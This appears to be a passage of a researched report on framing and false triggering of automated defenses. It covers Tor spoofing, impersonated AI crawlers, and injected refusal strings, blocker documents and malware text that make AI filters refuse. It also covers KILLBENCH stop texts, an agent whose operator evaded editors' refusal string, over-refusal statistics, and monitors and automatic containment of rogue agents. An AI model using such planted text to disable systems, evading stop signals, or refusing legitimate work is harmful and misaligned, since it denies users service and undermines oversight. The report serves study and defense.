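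Italy's Piracy Shield, run by the communications regulator AGCOM, allows even less time for checking. Approved rights holders report illegal streams, mainly of live sport, and internet providers must block the reported domain or IP address within 30 minutes. The deadline makes sense for a football match, since a block the next day is useless. On 19 October 2024, the system blocked a domain that Google Drive uses for downloads, and users in Italy lost access to their files for hours.

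The Google Drive block seems to have been a mistake. As with Content ID, approving reporters in advance doesn't stop them from making errors. It does make clear who is responsible for each report, which AdGuard could not establish in WAAD's case. Someone who took over an approved reporter's account might be able to block an innocent site on purpose, although no such attack on Piracy Shield is known.

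A list of important domains that nobody can block without human review would prevent some of these mistakes without slowing down most reports. Google Drive would be an obvious candidate, but a marketplace for independent games might not be.

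## Forged traffic and impersonated AI agents

People who make false abuse reports usually write them themselves, but in October 2024 an attacker got strangers' security software to do it. The target was Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website by passing each connection through several volunteer-run servers called relays. The attacker sent packets, the small chunks in which data crosses the internet, to networks around the world and falsely marked them as coming from Tor relays. Some of those networks complained to the relays' hosting providers, and some providers suspended servers that hadn't sent the packets.

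Spoofing is sending traffic under someone else's address or name. The attacker used it for framing, which means making an innocent party look guilty so that a defense acts against it.

### Why a first packet proves little

Every packet carries the numerical addresses of its sender and recipient, but networks need only the recipient's address to forward it. A sender can therefore write a false return address, as on an envelope, unless its own network checks the address.

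Most web pages and remote logins use a protocol called TCP, which opens each connection with an exchange of three packets.

1. The caller sends a packet, called a SYN, that asks to connect.
2. The server picks a 32-bit number and sends it in a reply, called a SYN-ACK, to the return address on the first packet.
3. The caller sends back that number plus one, and the connection opens.

Anyone can carry out the first step under a false address, but the reply goes to the address's real owner. The attacker doesn't see the number in that reply and has to guess it from about 4.3 billion possibilities. A completed exchange is therefore strong evidence that the caller can receive traffic at the address it gave. It doesn't prove that the owner is to blame, because somebody may have broken into the owner's computer.

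Spoofing also leaves traces at the real owner's end. Their computer receives replies to connections it never opened, which engineers call backscatter.

All of this had happened before 2024. Rapid7's *The Masked SYNger* (2020) investigated a record wave of spoofed scans, which are attempts to find computers that accept connections. In every case Rapid7 examined, the supposed sender never completed the connection.

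### From stray packets to suspended servers

In the attack on Tor, the attacker sent SYN packets with relays' addresses forged as the source, mostly to port 22, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Security software at the receiving networks recorded the packets as a scan, looked up who hosted the address, and emailed the host a complaint. The host then forwarded the complaint to the relay's operator or suspended the server. The complaints were accurate in that packets bearing those addresses had arrived.

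*Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the Tor Project's account, dates the first complaints to 20 October. They concerned the servers that maintain Tor's list of relays. Most of the attack used the addresses of non-exit relays, which pass traffic within Tor and don't connect to outside websites. Relaying traffic this way doesn't involve trying strangers' login ports, but a host would need to know something about Tor to realize this.

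Hetzner, a German host, forwarded Bourdon a complaint about connections that did not appear in his logs. But all four of his machines that ran Tor relays were receiving backscatter from port 22 on computers around the world. On 29 October, in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, he asked other relay operators whether they were seeing the same thing. Another operator had eleven addresses at Hetzner and got complaints about only the three that ran relays, which suggested that the attacker was singling out Tor.

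Many of the complaints came from one company, WatchDogCyberDefense. *Re: A plea to ignore abuse reports* (Corallo, 2024) quotes a message in which Bourdon says the company automatically complained about any address that sent a SYN packet to port 22 on its network, without trying to filter out spoofed packets. As a test, one relay operator blocked the company's network at his firewall on 30 October, and he still received a complaint about traffic on 3 November. Another complaint listed nine connection attempts over two days, which would come to roughly half a kilobyte of data.

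The company told Bourdon that it also checked addresses with VirusTotal, a service that collects security vendors' verdicts. An operator in the Privacy Guides thread *Someone is attacking Tor right now* says a company sent him the VirusTotal page for his address as proof that his server had malware. These verdicts are weak support if the vendors relied on reports of the same spoofed packets, because they would not be independent evidence. Nobody has shown that the vendors did so.

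Hosts reacted very differently to similar complaints. Hetzner's legal team told Bourdon that it didn't usually act on reports like these. OVH, a French host, sent one operator four complaints, never answered his replies and left his servers running. IONOS, a German host, locked the account of an operator called Marie, who lost ten servers at once. She later wrote that the complaints might not have been the only reason, because having about 13 servers at one euro a month could have looked like abuse. Carlo P. (2024) answered complaints from three hosts without losing a server, then a fourth, AvenaCloud, issued a suspension without explanation.

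Someone on the mailing list suggested that operators whose hosts disliked Tor or wouldn't understand spoofing could say the server might have malware and they were looking into it, since hosts hear that all the time. An innocent operator might get further with this false explanation than by explaining spoofing.

The attack did little damage to Tor as a whole. The Tor Project reported that "a few relays" went offline temporarily, although one of its staff told OCCRP that the number was 50 to 150 (*Unknown Hackers Attacked the Darknet During U.S. Election*, 2024). Even 150 is a small part of a network with thousands of relays. OCCRP also reported that some users lost access, but the Tor Project denies any effect on users. OCCRP dates the start of the attack to 29 October. The Tor Project gives an earlier date, which is probably right because the first complaints were about its own servers.

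### Finding the source

Relay operators couldn't stop the attack. One operator explained in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* that firewall rules on a relay have no effect on packets that never pass through it. Only the network where the packets enter the internet can easily block them, by refusing to forward packets whose return addresses don't belong to its customers.

Investigators can't use the false address to find where a packet came from, but each network's operator can see which neighboring network handed it over. With enough cooperation, investigators can trace the packets back to their source. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise, wrote that he was working with partners to "triangulate the true origin". On 7 November, gus (2024) announced that Morris and some anonymous contributors had helped to identify the source and shut it down. The announcement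 didn't name the source or explain the method. Some operators still saw what looked like backscatter the next day, and old complaints kept arriving.

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. A blog by people claiming responsibility said they wanted to punish distributors of child sexual abuse material. Morris doubted this and guessed that the attacker wanted Tor out of action around the US election on 5 November. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London, told OCCRP he saw no significant motive for that. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* describes a government that censors the internet as a likely culprit, while the Tor Project's spokesman said it didn't look like the work of a state.

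The attack could be repeated. Roger Dingledine, a founder of Tor, pointed out that it needs only a hosting provider that lets customers send packets with any source address. Such providers were supposed to have disappeared decades ago.

Companies that send automated complaints could prevent most of this harm by waiting for a completed connection before reporting an address. They would miss some real scanners, since many send a first packet and break off once a reply shows that the port is open. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, because a scan that never connects has done little damage. According to SecurityWeek, WatchDogCyberDefense said after the attack that it had started working on ways to identify spoofed addresses.

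False reports also make it harder for hosts to notice true ones. Corallo, who handles complaints for a network, says large hosts receive so much "garbage" that they can't look into it. He automatically discards reports from any network that doesn't answer his questions. This protects his customers from careless accusers, but he will also miss a true report from a network that never replies.

### Automated counterattack

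An automatic response to a spoofed address could cause far more harm than suspending a server. In 2014, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked US National Security Agency documents, told Wired about a program called MonsterMind. He said it would automatically detect and block foreign cyberattacks and could counterattack without human involvement. Snowden warned that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then retaliate against a Russian hospital.

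Snowden's account seems to be the only public evidence for the program, but his objection applies to any system of this kind. Requiring a completed exchange would rule out the method used against Tor. It wouldn't protect a hospital whose computers an attacker had broken into, because the traffic would really come from the hospital. Tor operators could ask for their servers back, but a government may not be able to undo a counterattack.

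### Names that any program can use

AI companies face a simpler kind of impersonation. They run crawlers, which fetch web pages to train AI models or answer users' questions, and AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing or running code. A program that requests a web page sends a name in a line of ordinary text called the user agent. Anthropic's crawler uses the name ClaudeBot, for example, but any program can send the same name.

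HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) examined two weeks of traffic to the company's customers' websites in July 2025. It found that 5.7% of the requests made under the names of 16 AI crawlers and scrapers were fake, or more than two million a day. The name most often faked was ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software uses when it fetches a page for a ChatGPT user. About one in six requests under that name came from an impostor. The impostors mostly copied content in bulk. They requested one site's listing for a luxury property more than 54,000 times.

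HUMAN sells protection against such traffic, and its figure depends on the address lists that AI companies publish. The company treats requests from just outside the official ranges as deliberate disguise, but some could have come from real crawlers at addresses missing from the lists. The three nearby addresses it names all end in zero, as addresses also do when logging software replaces the last part with zero for privacy. If that happened here, some of the requests may have come from inside the official ranges.

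Out-of-date address lists can make a real crawler look fake. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Apple added 4,656 addresses to its crawler's list in a single unannounced update in August 2026. A website still using the old list would have been missing two-thirds of the crawler's addresses, and could in good faith have accused the real crawler of being an impostor.

GreyNoise's *Threat actors posing as AI crawlers* (2026) has stronger evidence of impersonation, because the visitors also did not behave like crawlers. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, scanners at 824 addresses used six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. None of the addresses was on the companies' published lists, and all the requests had the same software fingerprint, a pattern in how a program builds its requests. Under these names, the scanners looked for passwords and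 cloud access keys and never requested robots.txt, the file that contains a site's rules for crawlers. Anthropic's real crawler requested that file more than any other.

These scanners had to complete the opening exchange to make their requests, so the addresses were real and only the names were false. The addresses may have belonged to hijacked computers, though, and GreyNoise doesn't say who was behind the scans.

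HUMAN thinks the impostors choose names that websites tend to let in, and neither investigation suggests that they wanted AI companies to take the blame. In GreyNoise's data, the same software fingerprint appeared with more than 1,500 user agents over 90 days, most of them ordinary browsers. One of the six crawler names was Google-Extended, which no Google crawler sends, and somebody trying to frame Google would probably have picked a name that Google uses.

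But someone who wanted to frame a company could use the same technique. A website owner who saw what looked like ClaudeBot requesting passwords might well block Anthropic or report it. The forged name matched the real one exactly, so the owner would have to check the address the requests came from to discover the forgery.

### Whose traffic was it?

The name on a request can also be too vague to identify the sender. In August 2025, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of secretly crawling sites that had blocked its declared crawlers. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from the declared crawlers and another three to six million from crawlers disguised as an ordinary browser.

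Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed millions of disguised requests to it. Perplexity said the requests came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers, and that it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service.

Cloudflare had also created new websites that barred all crawlers, then asked Perplexity about them and received details of their contents. This is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages it wasn't supposed to read. But it doesn't show who made the millions of other requests, so Cloudflare could still have been wrong about how often Perplexity did this.

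Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic. If Perplexity's account is correct, Cloudflare blamed it for traffic from other customers of a shared browser service. Someone could cause the same mistake deliberately by renting browsers from the service a competitor uses and misbehaving with them, although there is no evidence that anyone did so here.

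### What a signature proves

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that would make crawler names much harder to fake. The company behind a crawler or agent creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own domain (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). The company's software signs each request with the private key, and the website fetches the public key to check the signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, September 2026 draft) adds a line to the request that gives the public key's location.

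An impostor can copy the name ClaudeBot but can't produce Anthropic's signature without the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that the sender had access to the signing domain's key. Signature checks also don't depend on IP address lists, so a company can add servers without making its crawler look fake.

Few companies had adopted the system by late 2026. In August, PPC Land described adoption among AI companies as limited. HUMAN says that OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests. According to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), Meta began signing requests from its Muse agent and one of its crawlers around 12 October without announcing it, but only a few carried a signature.

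Signing only some requests does little against framing. If most of Meta's genuine requests are unsigned, an unsigned request in Meta's name might be real, so an impostor can leave the signature out. Meta also can't prove that it didn't send the request. A missing signature becomes good evidence of forgery only once a company signs all its requests and says so publicly.

Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that even a valid signature shows a website who is asking but not whether to let them in. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) add in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that someone with a valid cryptographic identity could secretly swap the AI model behind it for a malicious one. Loosemore (2026) points out in *Know Your Agent* that some agents work inside a customer's own browser, where a website may be unable to distinguish them from the customer.

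A signature can strengthen a false accusation. If an attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in text it reads, the agent may misbehave while its company's software keeps signing its requests. These genuine signatures would point to the company, much as a banned post on a hijacked Instagram account points to the owner.

An attacker might be able to get an AI service blocked without hijacking anything. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that one AI service may act for millions of people while websites can identify only the service. An attacker could open an ordinary account and tell the service's agent to do something abusive on a particular website. If the website responded by blocking the whole service, every other user of the service would lose access. No such attack seems to be on record, but it would resemble posting a phishing page on a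 site such as itch.io and then reporting the page to get the whole site taken down.

### False accusations between agents

Some AI agents pass work to one another, sometimes across companies. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to record which agent did what. After completing its part of a task, each agent signs a message containing its result, the remaining work, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous message. Changing an earlier message changes its hash, so an auditor who checks the chain later can detect tampering.

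The auditor can't tell which agent is at fault when one agent, B, rejects a message from another agent, A, because the signature is invalid. B can show the auditor a garbled message, and A can show a correct one. Either A sent the garbled version or B made it up, and the invalid signature doesn't show which, because anyone can produce one. The auditor would need a trusted third party to have watched the exchange.

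Laws and colleagues prove that, since B rejected A's message, at least one of the two agents must be malicious. If both were honest, A would have signed the message correctly, the network would have delivered it unchanged, and B would have accepted it.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two messages with the same hash, and that each public key belongs to the right agent. It also assumes that messages between honest agents arrive unchanged and that honest agents follow the protocol exactly. The last two assumptions may not hold in practice. A software bug, or an outdated copy of A's public key, could make B reject a valid message. An auditor who applied the result mechanically would then wrongly conclude that A or B was malicious.

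Since the auditor can't choose between A and B, Laws and colleagues propose recording a flag against the link between them. A malicious agent should eventually collect flags on many links, while honest agents build up clean records with everyone else. How well this works depends on how the malicious agents behave. The three examples below show different ways to make four false accusations.

| False accusations | Flags against each liar | Flags against each victim |
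|---|---|---|
| One agent accuses four others once each | 4 | 1 |
| One agent accuses the same agent four times | 4 | 4 |
| Four agents accuse the same agent once each | 1 | 4 |

The liar stands out in the first case. In the second, the liar and the victim have identical records if both behave well toward everyone else. The system could stop the dispute by keeping the two apart, but that wouldn't show which of them was lying. In the third case, the victim looks like the culprit. Laws and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that malicious agents don't work together, but people do work together to mass-report Instagram accounts.

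The experiments didn't test the proposal either. They covered 13 attacks on teams of four agents, and none involved an agent falsely claiming to have received a bad message. The system's list of suspects included the malicious agent 98% of the time. For four of the attacks, the system always listed two agents, so one suspect was innocent.

When the signatures were valid but an agent had still misbehaved, a language model read the record and identified the agent responsible. It was instructed to assume that an attack had happened. That makes sense if users request an audit only when something has gone wrong, but a mistaken request could lead the model to blame an innocent agent. The tests used only records of real attacks, so they don't show how often this would happen. Even on these records, the model identified the wrong agent 17% of the time when the attacker had passed a false intermediate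 result to the next agent.

In *GroupGuard*, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who work together. Groups of five agents, two of them malicious, discussed questions for up to three rounds. In an attack called "targeted suppression", the two kept casting doubt on one honest agent, whether or not it was right. This misled the group into a wrong answer in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the AI model, compared with 32% to 47% when two attackers spread false facts without coordinating. Coordination helped the attackers considerably with two of the three models and made almost no difference with the third. The experiment measured wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether a group would expel the agent under attack.

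GroupGuard, the defense that Tao and colleagues propose, looks for an agent that is rapidly losing support and facing unusually heavy criticism from a few others. It treats the critics as suspects and gives them trap questions that malicious agents tend to answer differently from other agents. If they fail, it permanently blocks their messages to the rest of the group. Its detection accuracy for targeted suppression averaged between 71% and 85%, depending on the model.

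Honest agents that correctly criticize a dishonest one could produce the same pattern. The trap questions should protect them, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how many honest agents GroupGuard would wrongly cut off. A dishonest agent might provoke criticism to try to get GroupGuard to cut off its critics.

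## Text that makes an AI system refuse or stop

An attacker may be able to disable an AI system without framing it. Many systems refuse or stop when they read certain text, and strangers can often supply that text.

### Where the filter sits

Companies that offer an AI model usually place a safety filter between the model and its users. The filter is often a smaller AI model that reads each request and labels it safe or unsafe. If it labels a request unsafe, the main model never receives the request, and the user gets a refusal. Some filters also check the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off partway. Developers also train the main model itself to refuse dangerous requests.

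A filter checks the whole request, including material the user didn't write. Suppose an accountant asks an assistant to summarize twenty emails from suppliers, and one contains a paragraph that looks like a request for help with a weapon. The filter may reject the whole job, and anyone with the accountant's email address could have sent that paragraph.

Most research on attacking filters concerns jailbreaks, which get a harmful request past the filter. An attacker can also induce a refusal by making the filter treat a harmless request as a violation. This attacker only has to prevent a useful answer, whereas a jailbreaker has to get one. Stricter filters tend to hinder jailbreaks but make refusals easier to induce.

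Models also refuse harmless work when nobody is attacking them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized network defense competition. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. An attacker can take advantage of this sensitivity to certain words.

### Short strings and poisoned training

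*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in 2024) tested whether an attacker could reliably cause refusals. For the strongest attack, the attacker had to know the filter's internal parameters, which anyone can download for an open model such as Meta's Llama Guard. The attacker also had to add text to the victim's requests, for example by tampering with a prompt template, the standard wording that some software attaches to every request. An attacker could do this through a software flaw or a malicious download.

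The researchers tried this on three versions of Llama Guard and on Vicuna, a small open chatbot. Strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97% of harmless requests, including math and programming questions. The strings looked like odd fragments rather than harmful instructions. Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable than the original version, which suggests its developers had not focused on preventing this kind of error.

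The attack was weaker without access to the parameters. It still blocked up to 87% of requests on Llama Guard 3, but no more than 53% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 16% on GPT-4o. Strings prepared for Llama Guard 3 blocked under 1% of requests on GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted models through fine-tuning, which is extra training on a set of examples. After 20 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 78% of harmless requests, but only when they included an innocent-looking trigger sentence, which the attacker would also have to insert. The same method made GPT-4o refuse 12.5%.

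An attacker who can edit a victim's files or training data could do worse things than cause refusals. But refusals are hard to recognize as an attack, because the victim will probably blame an overcautious filter.

Randomly altering each request can break the attacker's string, and a protective prompt can counteract it. Both defenses reduced the attack's success, but they could leave the filter catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests while blocking over 10% of harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues also advise users to guard against phishing and to inspect their software by hand if many requests fail. An inspection might reveal a corrupted template, but it wouldn't keep hostile text out of an email or a web page.

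### Tests on newer systems

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, and newer models resist some of the early attacks. But they also process far more material from strangers, because many assistants search a collection of documents before answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that adding a single "blocker document" to such a collection could stop an assistant from answering a question.

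Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, compared old and new versions of this attack on nine models. One older method, which plants a crude harmful instruction, blocked answers to 75% of one set of questions on the small model Llama-3-8B but only 6% on GPT-5.2. Their own method plants ordinary-looking prose that makes the question seem risky to answer, such as a made-up court order protecting someone's identity. With one planted document per question, GPT-5.2 failed to answer between 69% and 95% of the questions it could otherwise answer, depending on the question set.

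The attacker didn't need any access to the target model. Documents prepared against one model often worked on others, which Li and colleagues attribute to developers training their models to refuse similar things. But the attacker has to write a new document for each question and get it into the collection. The method is therefore a poor way to shut down a whole service, though it could work well for suppressing the answer to one awkward question, much as a false copyright notice hides one article.

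None of the six defenses tested on GPT-5.2 worked consistently. Rewording the user's question cut the attack's success rate from 69% to 44% on one set of questions but had almost no effect on the other two. Checking whether each refusal was justified barely helped, because the planted document supplied a plausible reason to refuse.

Images can cause refusals too. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless pictures in ways people can't see, causing filters to misclassify them as violent or sexual. An attacker could post the pictures online and wait for people to upload them to an AI service. The attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time against four filters, whatever the user asked about the picture. It requires access to the filter's parameters, so it may not work against a company's private filter. If it did work there, a service that penalizes users for repeated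 violations might punish the innocent people who uploaded the pictures.

Other attacks stall the filter instead of triggering it. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted text that makes an AI agent's filter reason at such length that it runs up to 148 times slower. The agent stops working if its software waits for the filter to finish, but if the software times out and allows the action, the attacker has bypassed the filter.

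### Malware that provokes refusals

Criminals already use text that provokes refusals, mainly to hide malware from AI scanners. In June 2026, researchers found such text in a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through packages of reusable JavaScript code. The malicious file began with text about weapons, meant to trigger a safety filter. If a scanner refused to read the file and the surrounding software treated the refusal as a clean result, the malware would pass.

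In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) gave the file to several assistants. Claude's filter blocked the analysis however he submitted the file. Gemini's filter blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified the malware. In some blocked cases, the model started describing the malicious code before the filter erased its answer.

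The trick is spreading. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reports another case, which the security company ESET describes in *GuardBreaker*. But the technique is unreliable. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, studied 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI analysis, some of which told the AI that the file was harmless. The best techniques worked in about 35% of test runs. The text also has to be readable, so defenders can search for it. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) notes that conventional malware detection still works.

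Cohen recommends never counting a refusal as a pass and sending the file to other tools or a person instead. He also says that text written to manipulate a scanner is a warning sign. Both points are sensible, but if a scanner automatically rejected every file containing such text, an attacker could get an innocent project blocked by slipping the text into its code. None of these researchers reports such a case.

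### Anthropic's test string

For a time, anyone could stop Claude with a string of characters that Anthropic had published. A September 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* included the string so that developers could test how their software handled a refusal. The string always caused one, so developers didn't have to write a dangerous request.

The string also worked when someone else supplied it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists support tickets, shared chats and web pages among the places where an attacker could put it. If the software saved the string in a conversation's history, every later request would fail until someone removed it. Lukasz Olejnik warns on his blog that a document containing the string could end an automated audit before the checks ran. Aphyr, a blogger, described putting it on web pages to make Claude end any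 conversation in which it read them.

Wikipedia editors used the string in March 2026 against TomWikiAssist, a Claude-based agent that was writing articles in breach of the site's rules. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent fell silent after the first attempt. When another editor tried about a week later, the agent carried on and complained about the editor's conduct. Another look at the agent's public code suggested that the operator had changed it between the attempts. Gizmodo reports that the kill switch didn't work, which matches only the second attempt.

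*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post published under the agent's name, gives the agent's account. Whenever the agent fetched its Wikipedia talk page, its session ended without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then changed the software to replace the string before Claude could read it.

The editors had a good reason to stop TomWikiAssist. But anyone with a Wikipedia account could have posted the string, and it could have stopped a harmless Claude agent that read the same page. The string stopped affecting TomWikiAssist as soon as the operator understood the problem.

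Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and it no longer appears in the company's instructions. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic promising that flagged requests would visibly fall back to another model, Opus 4.8, and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal. By November, Anthropic was advising developers to set up automatic retries on a different Claude model. It also warned that a refusal doesn't register as a technical error, so software that checks only for errors will miss it.

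Falling back to another model should help when one filter wrongly blocks a request. Li and colleagues, who didn't test Claude, planted documents that make the main model itself refuse. Falling back may help less against these because, according to Anthropic's instructions, such a refusal arrives as ordinary text, so the software may not detect that it needs to retry.

### KILLBENCH

Text that can stop a harmless agent might also stop a dangerous one. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces a test of this called KILLBENCH, with 550 harmful prompts and 250 harmless tasks. The harmful prompts tell an agent, for example, to collect personal data or look for security holes in a website. The researchers put a stop text on the second web page each agent visited and recorded whether the agent quit.

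Researchers compared four kinds of text. The first was a direct command to stop, and the second was a legal warning that cited real computer crime laws. The third was a string of characters that software had optimized to cause refusals. The fourth, AutoGuard, was hidden text that software had selected because it stopped several different models.

The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and a version of Qwen with its safety training removed. On average, AutoGuard stopped 47% of the malicious agents that reached the text, the direct command 46%, the legal warning 23% and the tuned string 4%. Results varied widely by model. AutoGuard stopped 98% of agents in its best case, which used Grok-4.3, while the four texts averaged only 9% on Gemma 4.

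Lee and colleagues then gave the harmless tasks to agents running on GPT-5.2. To compare the damage with the benefit, they calculated

$$\text{cost per kill} = \frac{\text{drop in harmless-task success}}{\text{kill rate}}$$

The kill rate is the share of harmful prompts on which the agent stopped as soon as it encountered the text, before doing anything harmful. A cost of 1 means that each percentage point of kill rate comes with a one-percentage-point drop in harmless-task success. Without stop text, agents completed 78.66% of the harmless tasks.

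| Text on the page | Harmless tasks completed | Kill rate | Cost per kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 0.80% | 52.90% | 1.47 |
| Legal warning | 1.60% | 31.88% | 2.42 |
| Tuned string | 48.39% | 6.12% | 4.95 |
| AutoGuard | 22.00% | 49.96% | 1.13 |

Every text also disrupted harmless agents. Among the effective texts, AutoGuard disrupted them least, but it still eliminated almost three-quarters of their successes. The tuned string left the most harmless tasks intact, but only because it had little effect on any agent.

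The kill rates in the table understate how well the texts worked, because GPT-5.2 refused many harmful prompts before it reached the page. In GPT-5.2's basic setup, the direct command stopped 97% of the malicious agents that read it. It also eliminated 99% of the successes on harmless tasks, so it stopped nearly every agent that read it, whatever the task.

The cost measure also leaves out how many agents are malicious and how many are harmless. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a page with AutoGuard's text, and 100 of them are malicious. At the rates in the table, the text would stop about 50 malicious agents and ruin about 5,600 harmless tasks. The text would be worth posting only if the malicious agents were extremely dangerous or made up a much larger share of visitors.

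These results come from single runs, and the harmless-task results cover only one model. Every agent tested also saw the stop text. In practice, an agent might never visit the page that contains it or might skip that part of the page, so the texts would probably stop fewer agents of both kinds.

### Who should be able to stop an agent

KILLBENCH assumes that a website's owner posts the stop text, but many sites let anyone post. If shopping agents obeyed stop text, a seller could hide it in a review of a competitor's product and turn away every agent that read the page. Unlike someone filing a false copyright notice, the seller wouldn't have to persuade a platform to act, because the agents would stop by themselves.

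Agents could instead obey only authenticated signals, which carry a cryptographic signature from someone they recognize. That would block the seller, but also people with a real emergency. If an agent attacked a small website at night, the site's owner might have no recognized key. She would have to find someone who did, or reach a developer or government that could shut the agent down, while the attack continued.

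An open signal might not help her either, because a malicious operator can tell an agent to ignore it. When Lee and colleagues gave Grok-4.3 such an instruction, AutoGuard's kill rate fell from 71% to 31%. Operators of harmless agents would also have reason to block an open signal once people started abusing it, and if they all did, the signal would stop almost no agents.

Lee and colleagues suggest an authenticated channel through which a website's owner could tell agents what they may do on the site. It would be hard to abuse if owners could restrict agents only on their own sites. A forger would need the site's key, and an owner who misused the channel would mostly turn away their own visitors. In the meantime, the researchers suggest posting stop text only where agents can do the most damage, such as payment pages and bulk downloads. Agents that are only reading could then continue, but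 the text would still stop agents making legitimate payments.

Neither approach helps a victim whose website the agent never visits. Someone who receives many fraudulent emails from an agent could put a stop text in a reply, but an agent that obeyed it would also obey the same text from a prankster. If the agent accepts only signed signals from websites, the victim has no way to stop it directly.

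## Automatic containment of rogue AI and who could trigger it falsely

Automatic containment cuts off things an agent depends on, such as its login credentials or the computers it runs on, so unlike a stop text, it doesn't need the agent's cooperation. But a person or software still has to decide that the agent has gone rogue, meaning it is acting outside the control of its developer and operator. Anyone who can influence that decision might be able to get a harmless agent contained.

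### What companies can already stop

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then adopted a stricter rule for its own research, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). Detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects the staff to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

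Staff who think an alarm is 95% likely to be false should therefore still pause the run if they can't rule out that it's real. A framer would only need to keep them in doubt for half an hour. The rule is still reasonable, because a wrongful pause usually just delays OpenAI's work, while a missed breach could harm another company.

The monitoring covers training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a stronger model, it covers all tool use. People still decide whether to pause, but OpenAI plans to rely on them less. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff don't respond within a short time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

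OpenAI already stops some customers' work automatically. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the Astra model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that may be unauthorized. People using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may get to review the action and continue. A task that another company's software runs through OpenAI's API stops without that option. OpenAI warned that the system would occasionally stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity, but gave no estimate of how often. *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release in September, says the monitoring applies whenever customers use the model with tools.

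Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors can detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. In ten trials with 40 specially designed simulated attacks, the monitors missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Missing that many attacks gives a company reason to make its monitor more sensitive, which usually produces more false alarms.

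Businesses can also buy shutoff switches for their own agents. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a product from the software company Salesforce that flags suspicious behavior, such as leaking personal data, and can cut off an agent's access to the AI model it uses. A person must review a flagged agent before the product quarantines it, and an administrator can undo the quarantine in seconds. Axios reports that an operator can use the product to stop anything from a single request to a whole company account.

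Okta, which manages logins for businesses, has a kill switch for AI agents. Administrators must operate it by hand, disabling three separate components. The agent's existing access tokens keep working until they expire, unless somebody revokes them. Okta's support page lists automatic triggers as a future feature.

Some proposals would go much further. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid license, Axios reports. Similar technology exists, but the think tank says it would need to be made harder to get around.

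### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026, would let the US government order a shutdown. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise it will expire in early January. Lieu would be well placed to reintroduce it, because he joins the House Democratic leadership that month.

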